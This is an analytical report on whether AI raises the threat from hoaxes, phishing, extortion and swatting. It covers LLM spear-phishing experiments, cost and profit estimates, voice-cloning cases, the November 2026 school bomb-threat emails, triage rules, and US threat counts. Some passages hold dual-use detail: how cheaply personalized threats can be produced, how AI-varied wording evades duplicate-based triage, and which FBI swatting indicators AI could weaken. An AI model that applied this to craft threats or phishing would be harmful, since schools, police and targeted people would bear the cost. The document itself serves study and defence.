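*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 people recruited around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would count their clicks. A random quarter received an ordinary scam email, and 12 per cent of that group clicked its link. Another group received an email written by human experts, and 54 per cent clicked. For each remaining participant, an AI system searched the web for information about them, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The click rate for these emails was 54 per cent when the system worked alone and 56 per cent when a person could correct its work.

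The gap between 12 and 54 per cent does not measure the effect of personalization, though, because the experts sent their whole group the same email, about research jobs open to students of any subject. Emails tailored to each reader drew no more clicks than this well-written general one. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Personal details did seem to earn trust, since about 40 per cent of respondents in the AI groups mentioned them as a reason to believe the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the experts' group.

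In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write phishing emails with varying amounts of personal detail to 180 American workers, using facts the workers had supplied about their jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the worker's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level raised the average convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28 per cent. Going from the least to the most personal email therefore added about 7 points and roughly doubled the odds.

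The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do. They had also supplied the details themselves, whereas a real sender would get some wrong. Francia and colleagues found that incorrect or vague details made people more suspicious, so adding details can backfire.

Other research suggests a much larger effect. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) cites a study in which information from the target's social network raised the success rate from 16 to 72 per cent. For their own study, the researchers had five language models, all fairly old by then, write 17,916 emails using public posts by 200 Instagram users, at a reported cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email. Heiding and colleagues had paid about $0.04 per email, though that included searching the web for each target.

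The researchers did not send these emails to anyone, so their success figures don't measure clicks. Three AI judges decided whether each email had qualities such as persuasiveness and a believable sender, and they agreed with human reviewers almost 98 per cent of the time on a sample of 150 emails. Seventy people then took a survey that included rating how suspicious emails seemed, from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75, so they seemed slightly less suspicious than the genuine office emails mixed in with them, which averaged 3.11. Real phishing emails averaged 4.44.

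But the people rating the emails were not the Instagram users, so they could not notice a false detail. Typically only one or two facts in an email came from the target's posts, and the model had invented most of the other names and places. The actual target might have been harder to fool.

At these prices, cost would not stop a hoaxer from personalizing threats. Rewriting one for 10,000 schools would cost $20 to $40. If closing a school is worth $100 to the sender, as in the earlier invented example, an extra 0.4 cents per message breaks even if it raises the chance of a closure by 1 in 25,000. It is unclear whether the added details would change how a school responds.

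### Profit from saved labour

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Their formula for a phisher's hourly profit amounts to

emails per hour × (click rate × share of clicks that pay × $136 − cost per email) − hourly wage

where $136 is the average takings from a successful attack, and the wage is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job. The table assumes an American wage of $34.55 an hour and that 2.35 per cent of clicks pay, a figure the researchers borrowed from legitimate online marketing.

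| Email | Time per recipient | Expected takings per email | Hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' email, half an hour for each recipient | 30 minutes | $1.73 | −$31 |
| AI email | 1 minute | $1.72 | $66 |
| Experts' email, half an hour shared among 25 recipients | 1.2 minutes | $1.73 | $52 |

The first two rows are the researchers' own estimates. AI turns a loss into a profit entirely by saving time, because each email brings in about the same amount either way. That result assumes half an hour of expert work for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email for their whole group. If the half-hour is spread over 25 people, as in the last row, most of AI's advantage disappears.

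The same bomb threat suits every school equally well. A phishing email depends more on its recipient, since an offer of a research job would not interest a plumber. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that a shared phishing email would work less well on a larger and more varied audience.

Building the AI system also took about 260 hours, worth roughly $16,000. A phisher in a low-wage country would need between 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover that, depending on how many clicks earn money. Someone who wanted to close one school would never recover it, although a ready-made tool would remove most of the expense. The researchers left emails meant only to disrupt out of their calculations because the sender's gain is hard to value in money.

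### Nobody has to answer replies to a bomb threat

An older analysis explains why labour matters so much to scammers and so little to hoaxers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that a scammer's first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes time, and many of them eventually back out. In his model, pursuing everyone is profitable only if

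d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would eventually pay, C is the cost of pursuing one person, and G is the net gain from someone who pays. If 1 per cent of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that an implausible story helps scammers who can't tell in advance who will pay, because it puts off people who won't. Most people laugh at an email about secret Nigerian millions, so those who reply are unusually gullible and worth the scammer's time.

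AI could help a scammer by picking better targets or by taking over the correspondence. Suppose, with invented figures, that pursuing one person costs $20 of labour and a victim brings in $1,000. To break even, the scammer needs about 1 in 50 of the people pursued to pay. If software did the same work for 20 cents, about 1 in 5,000 would be enough, and many people who are not worth a scammer's time today would become worth pursuing.

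Someone who wants a school to evacuate does not have to build trust or collect money, and loses nothing if the principal ignores the threat. C is then close to zero. In that case, Herley writes, "there's little point in restraint", and the best strategy is to target everyone.

Herley treats the risk of arrest as negligible, but hoaxers cannot always do so. A live caller also spends several minutes on each school. Callers therefore have some reason to choose the schools most likely to react, and AI might help them choose. For someone sending emails in bulk, the risk of arrest and the time spent on each school are both tiny.

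A sender can also make up for less convincing threats by sending more of them. Suppose a generic threat has a 5 per cent chance of closing any one school, and personal details would double that chance. On average, a hundred generic emails would close five schools, and a hundred personalized ones would close ten. Two hundred generic emails would also close ten, and the extra hundred would cost at most five cents. A sender who wants only one closure, anywhere, has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one from the first hundred generic emails. These figures assume that each school decides independently. Schools that tell each other about the threats they receive may recognize a mass mailing, unless the sender varies the wording.

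A recipient's doubt is also less of a problem for a hoaxer than for a phisher. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, many workers who did not want to open the link chose to investigate the email instead. An investigation usually exposes a phisher's fraud, but it may give a hoaxer the disruption they wanted, and one cautious official is enough to order it.

Some recent callers seem to have needed little knowledge of their targets. In April 2026, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a man told an elementary school that he had planted bombs in its trash cans, bushes and ceiling, which almost any school has. Another caller that month threatened to attack a middle school with a rifle and gave his motive as "because that is what we do". The Kansas State caller even got the university's name wrong.

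Details could matter more during a live call, when the call-taker can ask questions. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends training call-takers to press for very specific facts about the place and the people there, because a distant caller who relies on public information is likely to make a mistake. AI could help such a caller find more facts and draw a larger response, though police would usually send someone anyway.

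Like fabricated evidence, personalization might help more where schools have learned to discount generic threats. A more convincing threat is also worth more to a pupil who wants one particular school to close than to a bulk sender, who can make do with another school. But the pupil already knows the principal's name and the layout of the building, so AI would mostly supply facts the pupil could have included without it.

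### When one particular person has to believe it

An extortionist needs the victim to pay, so frightening bystanders is not enough. The group behind the bitcoin bomb threats of December 2018 offers a rough comparison, because it had apparently also sent sextortion emails. Many of those quoted a real password from leaked data, and Cisco Talos traced about $146,000 to bitcoin accounts that two of the sextortion campaigns had used over roughly 60 days. The impersonal bomb emails earned almost nothing but caused much more public disruption.

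The sextortion emails differed from the bomb emails in more than the password. People who receive a bomb threat can call the police without embarrassment, while people who fear that a sexual video will get out may prefer to pay quietly. The bomb emails also demanded $20,000, compared with $1,000 to $7,000 in the sextortion campaigns. Some of the $146,000 may have come from other scams, because the senders reused accounts.

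This crude personalization did not need AI either, since ordinary software can paste a password into a template. A language model can also work out what would frighten each person, which is harder.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how personalization could help a criminal who has already broken into people's computers and wants to make money from the contents. Such criminals usually lock the files and demand a ransom, because reading everyone's messages in search of a secret would take too long. They usually have to choose between studying a few victims closely and attacking many in the same way. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let them tailor attacks to many victims.

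The researchers used the public emails of 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt, as a stand-in for stolen files. They gave a language model each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. The model connected clues from many messages and correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a coworker.

Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and they estimated that running it on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. In May 2025, they concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected this to change because the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 over the previous three years. If prices kept falling at those rates for another year and a half, a job that cost $3,000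 in May 2025 would cost $100 to $1,000 by late 2026, or roughly 70 cents to $7 per employee. At these projected prices, a single payment of $1,000 would cover the whole search.

Cheaper searching does not give a blackmailer access to anyone's computer, and collecting the money still leaves a trail for the police. The experiment also did not test whether anyone would pay. Blackmail over a real affair is not a hoax, but the same kind of search could help someone invent a threat that the victim would believe.

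### A mother's voice

In Lawrence, Kansas, a false threat aimed at one family led police to stop an innocent woman's car at gunpoint. According to the City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025), a woman told emergency dispatchers in September 2025 that a man was holding a gun to her mother's head and demanding money. She had received a call from her mother's number and heard her mother's voice in the background. Her brother had received the same call, and their mother was not answering her phone.

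Officers used a location-sharing app to track the phone to the mother's workplace. They were preparing to surround the building when the phone began to move, and they soon spotted a car with a man and a woman inside. In such a stop, officers draw their weapons, order the occupants to walk backwards towards them, and handcuff them. Both occupants complied. The woman was the mother, who had been driving a man she knew to pick up his car.

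The caller apparently wanted money, and the police response was a side effect. But personalization made the hoax much harder for a dispatcher to recognize. The woman who phoned the police was a real relative who believed what she was saying, and her brother could confirm getting the same call. A dispatcher who listened for a scripted voice or waited for a second report would not have detected the hoax.

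It is less clear how much AI contributed. The city blames voice cloning but does not explain how anyone established that, and the daughter heard the voice only in the background. In Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police*, a Kansas City police spokesman said victims rarely know whether the voice on such a call is real or AI. The mother's number may have convinced her children as much as the voice did, and callers could fake a number long before AI.

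The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615* (2026) describes a similar call in Boone County, Missouri, on 17 July 2026. A resident's phone showed their daughter's name and number, an apparent AI imitation of her voice said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in another city, unaware of the call. No payment or arrest was reported, so the call may have failed as extortion even though it set off a police search.

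A bomb threat in March 2026 also used an AI voice to demand money, but apparently without personalization. The caller told a police dispatcher that a bomb would go off unless someone paid $10,000, and refused to give any personal information. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that the caller ID was untraceable, but not whether anyone paid or the call caused an evacuation. The call looks badly aimed as extortion, because a dispatcher has no relative in danger and presumably no authority to spend $10,000. The AI voice may have helped hide the caller, but it gave the dispatcher no reason to pay.

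### One victim or a thousand

Harassers also need a particular target, but the target does not always have to believe the hoax. In swatting, the police have to believe the story and the victim only has to be at home. In February 2026, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a caller told police he had just shot his wife and gave the address of an online gaming company employee who had been swatted before. For a call like that, the most useful personal detail is a correct address. True details help more when the harasser threatens the victim directly, because a message that names someone's street or children is hard to dismiss as spam.

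AI saves little time for someone with a single victim. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, and a harasser with a grudge may be happy to spend longer. Doing this by hand for a thousand people would take about 560 hours, while their AI system would have done it for about $40. Tailored threats could therefore reach people whom nobody hates enough to research by hand, such as everyone on a staff list.

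The system profiled the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases, so profiling a thousand targets at that rate would produce about 40 mistakes. An extortionist who made this mistake would only lose a possible payment, but a swatter could send armed police to a stranger's home.

Personalization probably adds little for someone who wants mass disruption, because sending another generic email to another school is just as disruptive. It should matter more for extortion and harassment, where the sender needs a particular person to pay or be afraid. But the evidence for that larger effect is still thin and consists mostly of phishing experiments, cost estimates and a few cases in which the use of AI is uncertain.

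## Can AI-varied messages defeat triage based on repeated patterns?

A bulk sender can email one more school for almost nothing, but each extra copy makes the hoax easier to recognize. A school that receives a bomb threat usually cannot tell whether anyone else has received it. Police who hear from hundreds of schools in one morning can compare the emails, see the same wording and dismiss them together. If a language model wrote a different email for every school, the police could no longer use matching wording to identify the hoax.

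### Why copies are easy to dismiss

Identical wording shows that many threats are really one threat. The responder's example shows how much this matters. It assumed, with invented figures, that 1 in 100,000 bare threats was real, that responding to a real one would prevent $50 million of harm, and that sending a patrol car cost $200.

If 6,300 schools receive unrelated threats, sending a car to each costs $1.26 million and prevents an expected loss of $3.15 million, so the police should send the cars. Now suppose one person sent all 6,300 emails, and the chance that this person planted a bomb at one of the schools is still 1 in 100,000. The cars cost the same but prevent an expected loss of only $500. A sender with accomplices might plant several bombs, but not thousands.

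Evacuating the schools isn't justified in either case. If everyone followed the rule, a hoaxer who hid the connection between the emails would cause police to send thousands more patrol cars but wouldn't close any schools. In practice, schools often evacuate even when the rule wouldn't justify it.

Police can compare threats only if someone collects them, which is hard in a country without complete national records. The New Mexico Public Education Department says hoax calls and bomb threats typically come in clusters. It asks people to report each one immediately to a fusion center, an office that pools reports and passes them to police and the FBI. It also says that knowing others have received the same threat should inform the response. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), the FBI and two other federal agencies reported one January that many of the bomb threats then reaching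 synagogues, hospitals and airports had similar wording. The agencies had found no explosives, and they asked recipients to keep the details of every message.

### The emails of 11 November

On 11 November 2026, about 6,300 schools in Italy, more than 300 in Northern Ireland and many others in Scotland and the Republic of Ireland received an emailed bomb threat. The subject line in Ireland was "DEATH IS NEAR". The sender, who used the name Mikhail Andropov, claimed to have left one bomb in a plastic bag in the building and another in "your prime minister's car engine", wording that fit all the countries targeted.

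MacNamee (2026), in *Gardaí probe if AI agents were used in school bomb threats*, reports that schools in all these places received exactly the same email. The copies may have differed slightly, though. The Irish text called Andropov the leader of the "Red Owl" project, while a copy from Italy gave him another title, according to AsiaOne's *Hoax bomb alerts sent to schools in Italy, UK and Ireland* (2026), a Reuters story.

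Irish police called the email generic and not credible, and advised nobody to evacuate. They had received several hundred calls, and the prime minister, Micheál Martin, warned that contacting each school might take some time. Police in Scotland told schools that the emails alone did not warrant evacuation. *Bomb threat hoaxes prompt evacuation of Italian schools* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, reports that Northern Ireland's Education Authority noticed that the threat resembled a hoax from the month before. A Dublin teacher told CNN that her school received the threat at 10:55 a.m., asked staff to stay alert and carried on with the day.

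Accounts differ on whether every Irish and British school stayed open. MacNamee writes that many places that received the emails evacuated out of caution, and King (2026), in *Hundreds of schools across Europe evacuated over bomb threats*, reports that some schools in Ireland and Northern Ireland did so. CNN reported no evacuations there, and Reuters said the emails did not disrupt classes. Some schools may have evacuated before the police advice reached them.

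In Italy, a single threat text led at least 300 schools to evacuate, about 5 per cent of those that received it. That success rate would be poor for someone who wanted to close one particular school, but it was enough for a sender who wanted disruption.

Hoaxes had already disrupted flights and broadcasters the week before. MacNamee reports that emails under Andropov's name claimed there were bombs on planes and led flights across Europe to make emergency landings. Other reports make the link between that name and the flight threats less certain. InternetUA's *Європейські спецслужби підозрюють РФ в причетності до хвилі фейкових повідомлень* (2026) describes more than 50 threats against European aviation from 2 November. On 6 November an email signed by Andropov claimed responsibility for earlier flight threats, but Reuters could not confirm that it came from the same source. Investigators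 were also examining a message signed by a Russian far-right organization, according to Skai.gr's *Απειλές για βόμβες σε ευρωπαϊκές πτήσεις* (2026).

The 6 November emails went to newsrooms. According to Meduza's *European TV networks receive bomb threat emails from 'Mikhail Andropov'* (2026), the Irish broadcaster RTÉ had to air music and prerecorded messages for three hours, and Bulgaria's Nova TV evacuated its newsroom. So police already knew the sender's name when the schools wrote in five days later.

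### When the wording changed

After threats reached another 3,700 Italian schools on 12 November, the government told schools that a mass mailing is not by itself a sufficient reason to evacuate. The police still have to check each report, and the prefect (the central government's representative in the province) orders an evacuation only if there is concrete evidence of danger (Il Post, *Ci sono stati nuovi allarmi bomba in alcune scuole italiane*, 2026).

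This triage was tested on 16 November, when schools in several cities received a short email quite different from the Irish one. The writer claimed to have just been given the job of planting a bomb, which would explode in 40 minutes, according to Sky TG24's *Nuovo allarme bomba via mail alle scuole italiane, nessuna evacuazione* (2026). According to early reports, no school had evacuated.

New wording therefore did not bring back the reaction of 11 November. The rule applies to any mass mailing, whatever its text, and officials could see that many schools had written in at once. But this was an easy test, because the sender again used Andropov's initials, every school in Italy had heard of the hoax by then, and all the schools still seem to have received the same text.

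The rule may also have done less to reduce evacuations than the timing suggests. CalabriaNews24's *Allarmi bomba nelle scuole, trovato Mikhail Andropov* reports that over 10,000 schools were threatened and more than 300 evacuated in total on 11, 12 and 16 November. If at least 300 of those evacuations happened on the first day, there were probably few on the second, before the government had issued its instructions. Principals may have evacuated less often because of what they had learned from the news.

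Because the rule requires concrete evidence, it would also apply to a single email that no other school had received. The rule gives hoaxers less reason to vary their wording and more reason to fabricate evidence.

### Did the sender need AI?

Investigators were considering whether someone had used AI agents, programs that break a goal into steps and operate other software to carry them out. A source told MacNamee that this was "one theory being explored" because of the scale of the mailing.

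The scale of the threats is weak evidence because sending them in bulk takes little effort or money. A national security source told Reuters that the schools' addresses are public and that sending the threats was "as easy as drinking a glass of water". Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, also said it was too easy, and that anyone could email a school or an airline and say there was a bomb. Even before generative AI, sending 6,300 copies would have cost a few dollars at most at bulk rates.

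The identical text sent to every school is evidence against AI involvement, or at least against AI having written the threat, because a language model could have reworded it for each school for perhaps $40. An AI agent might still have gathered the addresses or set up the accounts, but ordinary software can do that too.

By 18 November the police had found a man in Phoenix, Arizona, who uses the pseudonym Mikhail Andropov online and had written to the Italian embassy in Washington to complain that someone was misusing it. CalabriaNews24 reports that the FBI ruled out his involvement and that investigators still did not know whether one person or several had sent the threats. Once newspapers have printed a hoaxer's name or text, anyone can copy it. This matters much more to detectives than to a principal deciding whether to evacuate.

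### Signs in the call and signs around it

Repetition is only one of the patterns responders look for. The FBI's August 2026 notice lists signs of swatting in what the caller says and in how and where the call arrives.

| FBI indicator | Where it lies | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calm or scripted delivery | In the message | Weaker, because software can add panic and hesitation |
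| Vague details, or answers that change | In the message | Weaker, though invented details may fail a check |
| Mispronounced names of streets, cities or buildings | In the message | Weaker |
| Internet phone number, often shown as zeros, nines or blocked | Outside it | Almost none |
| Call to a non-emergency line or a public building | Outside it | Almost none |
| Call from another country | Outside it | Almost none |
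| No other callers | Outside it | Small, unless software imitates more witnesses |

AI may make a distant hoaxer sound exactly like a frightened local teacher, but it does not change how the phone network routes the call. The hoaxer still has to use the police department's ordinary number, and police still receive no calls from the teacher's colleagues.

Signs outside the message can also mislead dispatchers or be missing. Many honest people use internet phones, and a frightened parent may call the school's front desk. A pupil who makes a hoax call from across the street may show only one of these signs, the lack of other callers. Dispatchers who lose the first three clues would therefore find local hoaxers harder to spot than foreign ones, although local hoaxers had less need of AI to pronounce street names correctly.

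Hoax callers have also not yet used AI to remove the clues in their messages as thoroughly as they could. The calls to Vermont schools in June 2026 used an AI voice, but police could still notice that the delivery sounded scripted and the text was repeated.

The FBI's list is mainly about phone calls. An emailed threat has no accent or tone, but it has a sending address, a time of arrival and a number of recipients. The emails to Irish schools came from a Taiwanese domain name, which seems inconsistent with the sender's claim to have just left a plastic bag in a school in Limerick.

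### What AI has done to spam

Spam filters have had to deal with varied wording for longer than the police have, and on a far larger scale. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda studied unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. According to Channel Insider, they attributed 51 per cent of spam to AI, but only 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes the study as the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing.

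Bulk senders had thus taken up AI faster than targeted fraudsters, even though personalization ought to help the fraudsters more. According to Columbia University's summary, senders use language models to "polish" their emails and to generate several versions of the same message. These versions could defeat a filter that looks for copies. They could also be used to find out which version works better, since Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that senders run A/B tests.

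Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told Shein that AI-written spam is not a worry as long as it remains text. The study supports him only in part. It examined emails already classed as spam or malicious, so it shows that senders vary their wording but does not measure how many more emails reach an inbox as a result.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured how similar AI-written phishing emails for the same person were, using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Identical texts score 1. These emails scored between 0.20 and 0.23, so two of them with 100 distinct words each would share about 33 to 37, many of them presumably common words like "the" and "you". Software that looks for near-copies would miss the connection between them. The spammers of 2018 also varied their emails by mixing alternative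 phrases into a template, but those emails all reused pieces of the template, which a filter can look for.

Filters that judge each email separately have mixed results. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports tests of several such filters on phishing emails written by the language models ChatGPT and Llama. One simple statistical filter caught 59 or 64 of the 88 emails, depending on how the researchers had cleaned up the text, so it missed at least a quarter. The models' safeguards hampered the test, and the researchers
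 discarded most of the roughly 300 emails they generated because they were unconvincing.

Language models can do better at this than word-counting filters, particularly when told what to look for. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early version of the chatbot Claude recognized the malicious intent of one of four emails written by a GPT model, and of all four when asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. Four emails is a very small sample, and a filter that suspects everything will also block innocent mail. In a larger test by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, AI judges sorted 200 emails into spear phishing and other mail and disagreed with human reviewers on only two.

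*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) provides 23,100 reworded emails for testing such filters, both on the text alone and with information about the sender, links and attachments. The FBI's list is divided in much the same way. A hoax threat usually has no link or attachment, so a filter has less information to use than it does with phishing.

Even when a filter catches bomb threats, a school cannot let it delete them unread, because one might be real. The police also need to know which threats are connected.

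### Counting threats instead of matching them

AI can also help the police match threats that are worded differently. Software can turn each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An email about a bomb in a plastic bag and one about explosives in a shopping bag would then have similar embeddings even if they shared few words.

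Similar meaning is much weaker evidence of a common source than identical wording, though. Two strangers will almost never write the same hundred words by chance, but they may easily both claim there is a bomb in the gym. A similar incident in Cork two days before the mass emails was the work of a young teenager, according to The Irish Times' *Gardaí investigating series of bomb threats to schools* (2026). Software that grouped threats by meaning might have counted the teenager's as part of the international campaign.

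How sure the police have to be depends on what they would lose by being wrong. In the invented example, ignoring a threat that turns out to be unrelated to the campaign means accepting an expected loss of $500, and sending a car costs $200. If r is the probability that an email belongs to a known hoax campaign, the police should send a car when

(1 − r) × $500 > $200

They can therefore skip the car once r passes 60 per cent. For a more alarming threat, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real if it is unrelated, the $500 becomes $50,000 and r has to pass 99.6 per cent.

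A large campaign can reach even that level through volume alone, before anyone compares the emails' wording. Suppose a country's schools normally receive ten emailed threats a day, then receive 6,300 in one morning. If about ten of those are unrelated to the campaign, any one email has a 99.8 per cent chance of belonging to it, however original its wording.

Small campaigns are harder to recognize by volume. If 20 hoaxes arrive on a day with ten unrelated threats, each email has a 67 per cent chance of being part of the campaign. That is high enough to justify not sending a car for an ordinary threat, but far too low for an alarming one. Identical wording would have linked the hoaxes to one another, so AI-varied text helps someone who sends 20 emails much more than someone who sends 6,300. News coverage lowers the probability further because it inspires copycats, which increase the number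 of unrelated threats when the campaign is at its height.

Investigators with more time can link threats in other ways. Eurojust's *Breakthrough in case of mass bomb threats against schools* announced that police had detained a suspect over threats to schools, shopping malls and other institutions in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Latvia. He had allegedly used various email addresses and the messaging service Telegram since at least 2024, and the joint team identified him in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in July 2025, according to Lrytas' *Ukrainoje sulaikytas vyras, įtariamas siuntinėjęs grasinimus tūkstančiams Europos mokyklų ir įstaigų* (2026). Investigators eventually linked the threats despite the different addresses, but a school has to decide how to respond long before such work is finished.

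The Italian email of 16 November gave schools 40 minutes. To recognize a campaign in that time, police need most of the reports in one place, and Irish police were still working through several hundred phone calls on the day of the first mailing. Software that sorted reports as they came in would shorten the delay, but schools could follow a rule they already knew without waiting for anyone to finish counting the reports.

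## Have hoaxes increased since AI voice and text tools spread?

If production cost never held hoaxers back, the number of hoaxes should have kept rising and falling with their motives and arrests after AI tools became common. If AI has made a difference, there should now be more hoaxes, more places threatened at once, or more disruption from each hoax. ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass audience, came out on 30 November 2022, and easy-to-use voice generators spread over the following year, so the years up to 2022 can serve as a rough baseline.

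A rise in hoaxes that use AI would not show that hoaxes have increased overall, because some callers may only have replaced their own voices with synthetic ones.

### The federal count of bomb threats

The United States Bomb Data Center, part of ATF, has counted bomb threats for long enough to compare years before and after AI voice and text tools spread. ATF's *Bomb Threats Across the U.S* gives the total for 2014, and CISA gives the one for 2022. The latest totals come from ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* and *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. The figures for 2021 and 2023 are calculated from percentage changes that the two agencies published a year later.

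| Year | Bomb threats | Of which at schools | What the Center counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,693 | 397 | Reports from police and other agencies |
| 2016 | 1,536 | 529 | Reports from police and other agencies |
| 2021 | about 1,880 | | Agency reports plus news and other open sources |
| 2022 | 2,538 | | Same as 2021 |
| 2023 | about 3,210 | | Same as 2021 |
| 2024 | 3,148 | 1,037 | Same as 2021 |
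| 2025 | 2,103 | 555 | Same as 2021 |

The Center began adding open sources in 2021, so the difference between 2016 and 2021 may be due only to the new method. The last five years are easier to compare with each other.

Threats rose by 35 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, and by about another 27 per cent in 2023. Because the growth began before the tools arrived and was faster then, the 2023 rise alone is weak evidence that AI was responsible. The count then fell by 2 per cent in 2024 and by a third in 2025, while AI voices and text kept getting better and cheaper. The 2025 total was 17 per cent below that of 2022.

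The actual number of bomb threats may have fallen less than the recorded number. ATF gives three possible reasons for the recorded fall: fewer open-source reports, changes in how agencies report, and fewer actual threats. Reports of suspicious packages rose slightly, from 6,227 to 6,289. This is some evidence that threats really fell, since a general decline in agency reporting should have reduced other categories too. The evidence is weaker because the bomb threat count depends partly on news coverage.

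The sceptics' explanation doesn't fully fit the figures either. Police arrested Alan Filion in January 2024, yet bomb threats barely fell that year. The surge after the Apalachee shooting and the threats in Springfield may have kept the 2024 total high, but the annual figures can't confirm this. In 2025, threats to schools fell by 46 per cent and threats to everyone else fell by 27 per cent, so whatever caused the decline did not affect only people who swat schools.

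### Counts of school swatting

The federal count covers bomb threats, so it misses the many swatting calls that falsely report a gunman. The Educator's School Safety Network has used the same method since 2016, apart from a gap during the pandemic. Its count of false active-shooter reports peaked at 446 in 2022–23 and fell to 124 by 2024–25.

The peak year began with a wave of hoaxes before ChatGPT was released. *Police Nationwide Besieged by False School Shooting Calls* (Police Magazine, 2022) reports that WIRED found 92 false reports of school shootings in 16 states between 13 and 30 September 2022. That is about five a day, and three-quarters of the number the Network found in all of 2024–25. WIRED also used police records and interviews, so it probably caught some calls that the Network would have missed, but the gap is too wide for this to be the only explanation.

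Other totals are much higher. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports more than 850 verified school swatting calls for 2023–24, over five times the 158 that the Network found for the same country and school year. The Network's reliance on media reports explains part of the gap.

David Riedman, who kept the most detailed tally of swatting calls for 2023, has stopped tracking them. When VTDigger reported in June 2026 that swatting seemed to have become more common, it had to rely on his old figure of 728. Riedman had written a year earlier that there were "still a few swatting calls per week", far fewer than in February and March of 2023.

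### The 2026 survey

The best evidence on AI voices comes from a survey that the Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO ran from 4 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. Of the 706 respondents who could answer, 641 (91 per cent) had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year. Another 60 could not say because their centre had no way to track such incidents.

These percentages do not describe American emergency call centres in general. The Alliance's report often counts each response as a centre, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 individual professionals, so several colleagues may have reported the same call. People who had recently handled a hoax also had more reason to fill in a survey about hoaxes.

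The survey also recorded 262 encounters with AI-generated voices. If each came from a different respondent, that is 34 per cent of all respondents, or 41 per cent of those who had dealt with swatting.

Press reports put AI use at about 14 per cent, which matches neither figure. That is probably AI's share of all the techniques respondents mentioned. They could evidently mention more than one, since 549 flagged caller ID spoofing (making a call appear to come from another number) and 466 flagged internet phone services, which together exceed 766. If there were about 1,870 mentions in all, the 262 mentions of AI would be 14 per cent. That share would fall if respondents mentioned other techniques more often, even if AI calls stayed just as common.

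The same percentage can also come from counting incidents. In the survey, 473 respondents had handled one to five, 100 had handled six to ten, and 68 had handled more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each group gives

473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11 = 1,821 incidents

and 262 is 14 per cent of 1,821. But this works only if every respondent had the fewest incidents possible, nobody reported a colleague's call, and each of the 262 encounters was a single call. With three, eight and fifteen incidents in the three groups, the total would be about 3,240 and AI's share 8 per cent. If some respondents had heard several AI voices, the share would be higher. The published figures therefore do not establish what proportion of swatting calls used AI.

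These figures also depend on whether call-takers could recognize AI by ear. According to the Alliance, staff identified it by a robotic tone, flat cadence or unusual phrasing. Those are signs of bad synthetic speech, so a good AI voice could have passed as human, as many did in Müller and Choong's game. Old text-to-speech programs and voice changers, which hoaxers used years ago, also sound robotic but don't need generative AI. The 262 could therefore be far too low or somewhat too high.

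The survey also cannot show a trend, because nobody asked the same people the same questions in 2022. The Alliance's report refers to a "statistical surge" in swatting, but states that the survey captures only one point in time.

### Automated calls to schools in 2026

Several waves of automated calls reached American schools in 2026. Officials and journalists blamed AI for some of them, usually without explaining how they knew.

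| Place and date | Who called it AI, and on what grounds | How schools responded |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 14 January | Sheriffs; grounds unclear | Lockdowns, searches and late starts; at least one evacuation |
| Kentucky, early May | State police suspected robocalls and did not mention AI | No details released |
| Vermont, June | Journalists described a garbled, AI-generated voice reading one script | Evacuations in four communities, with pupils sent home |
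| Georgia, August | A sheriff and a superintendent, who cited state and federal investigators | One district cancelled classes; a school in another briefly evacuated |
| Dearborn, Michigan, 9 November | Described as automated robocalls | One school evacuated |

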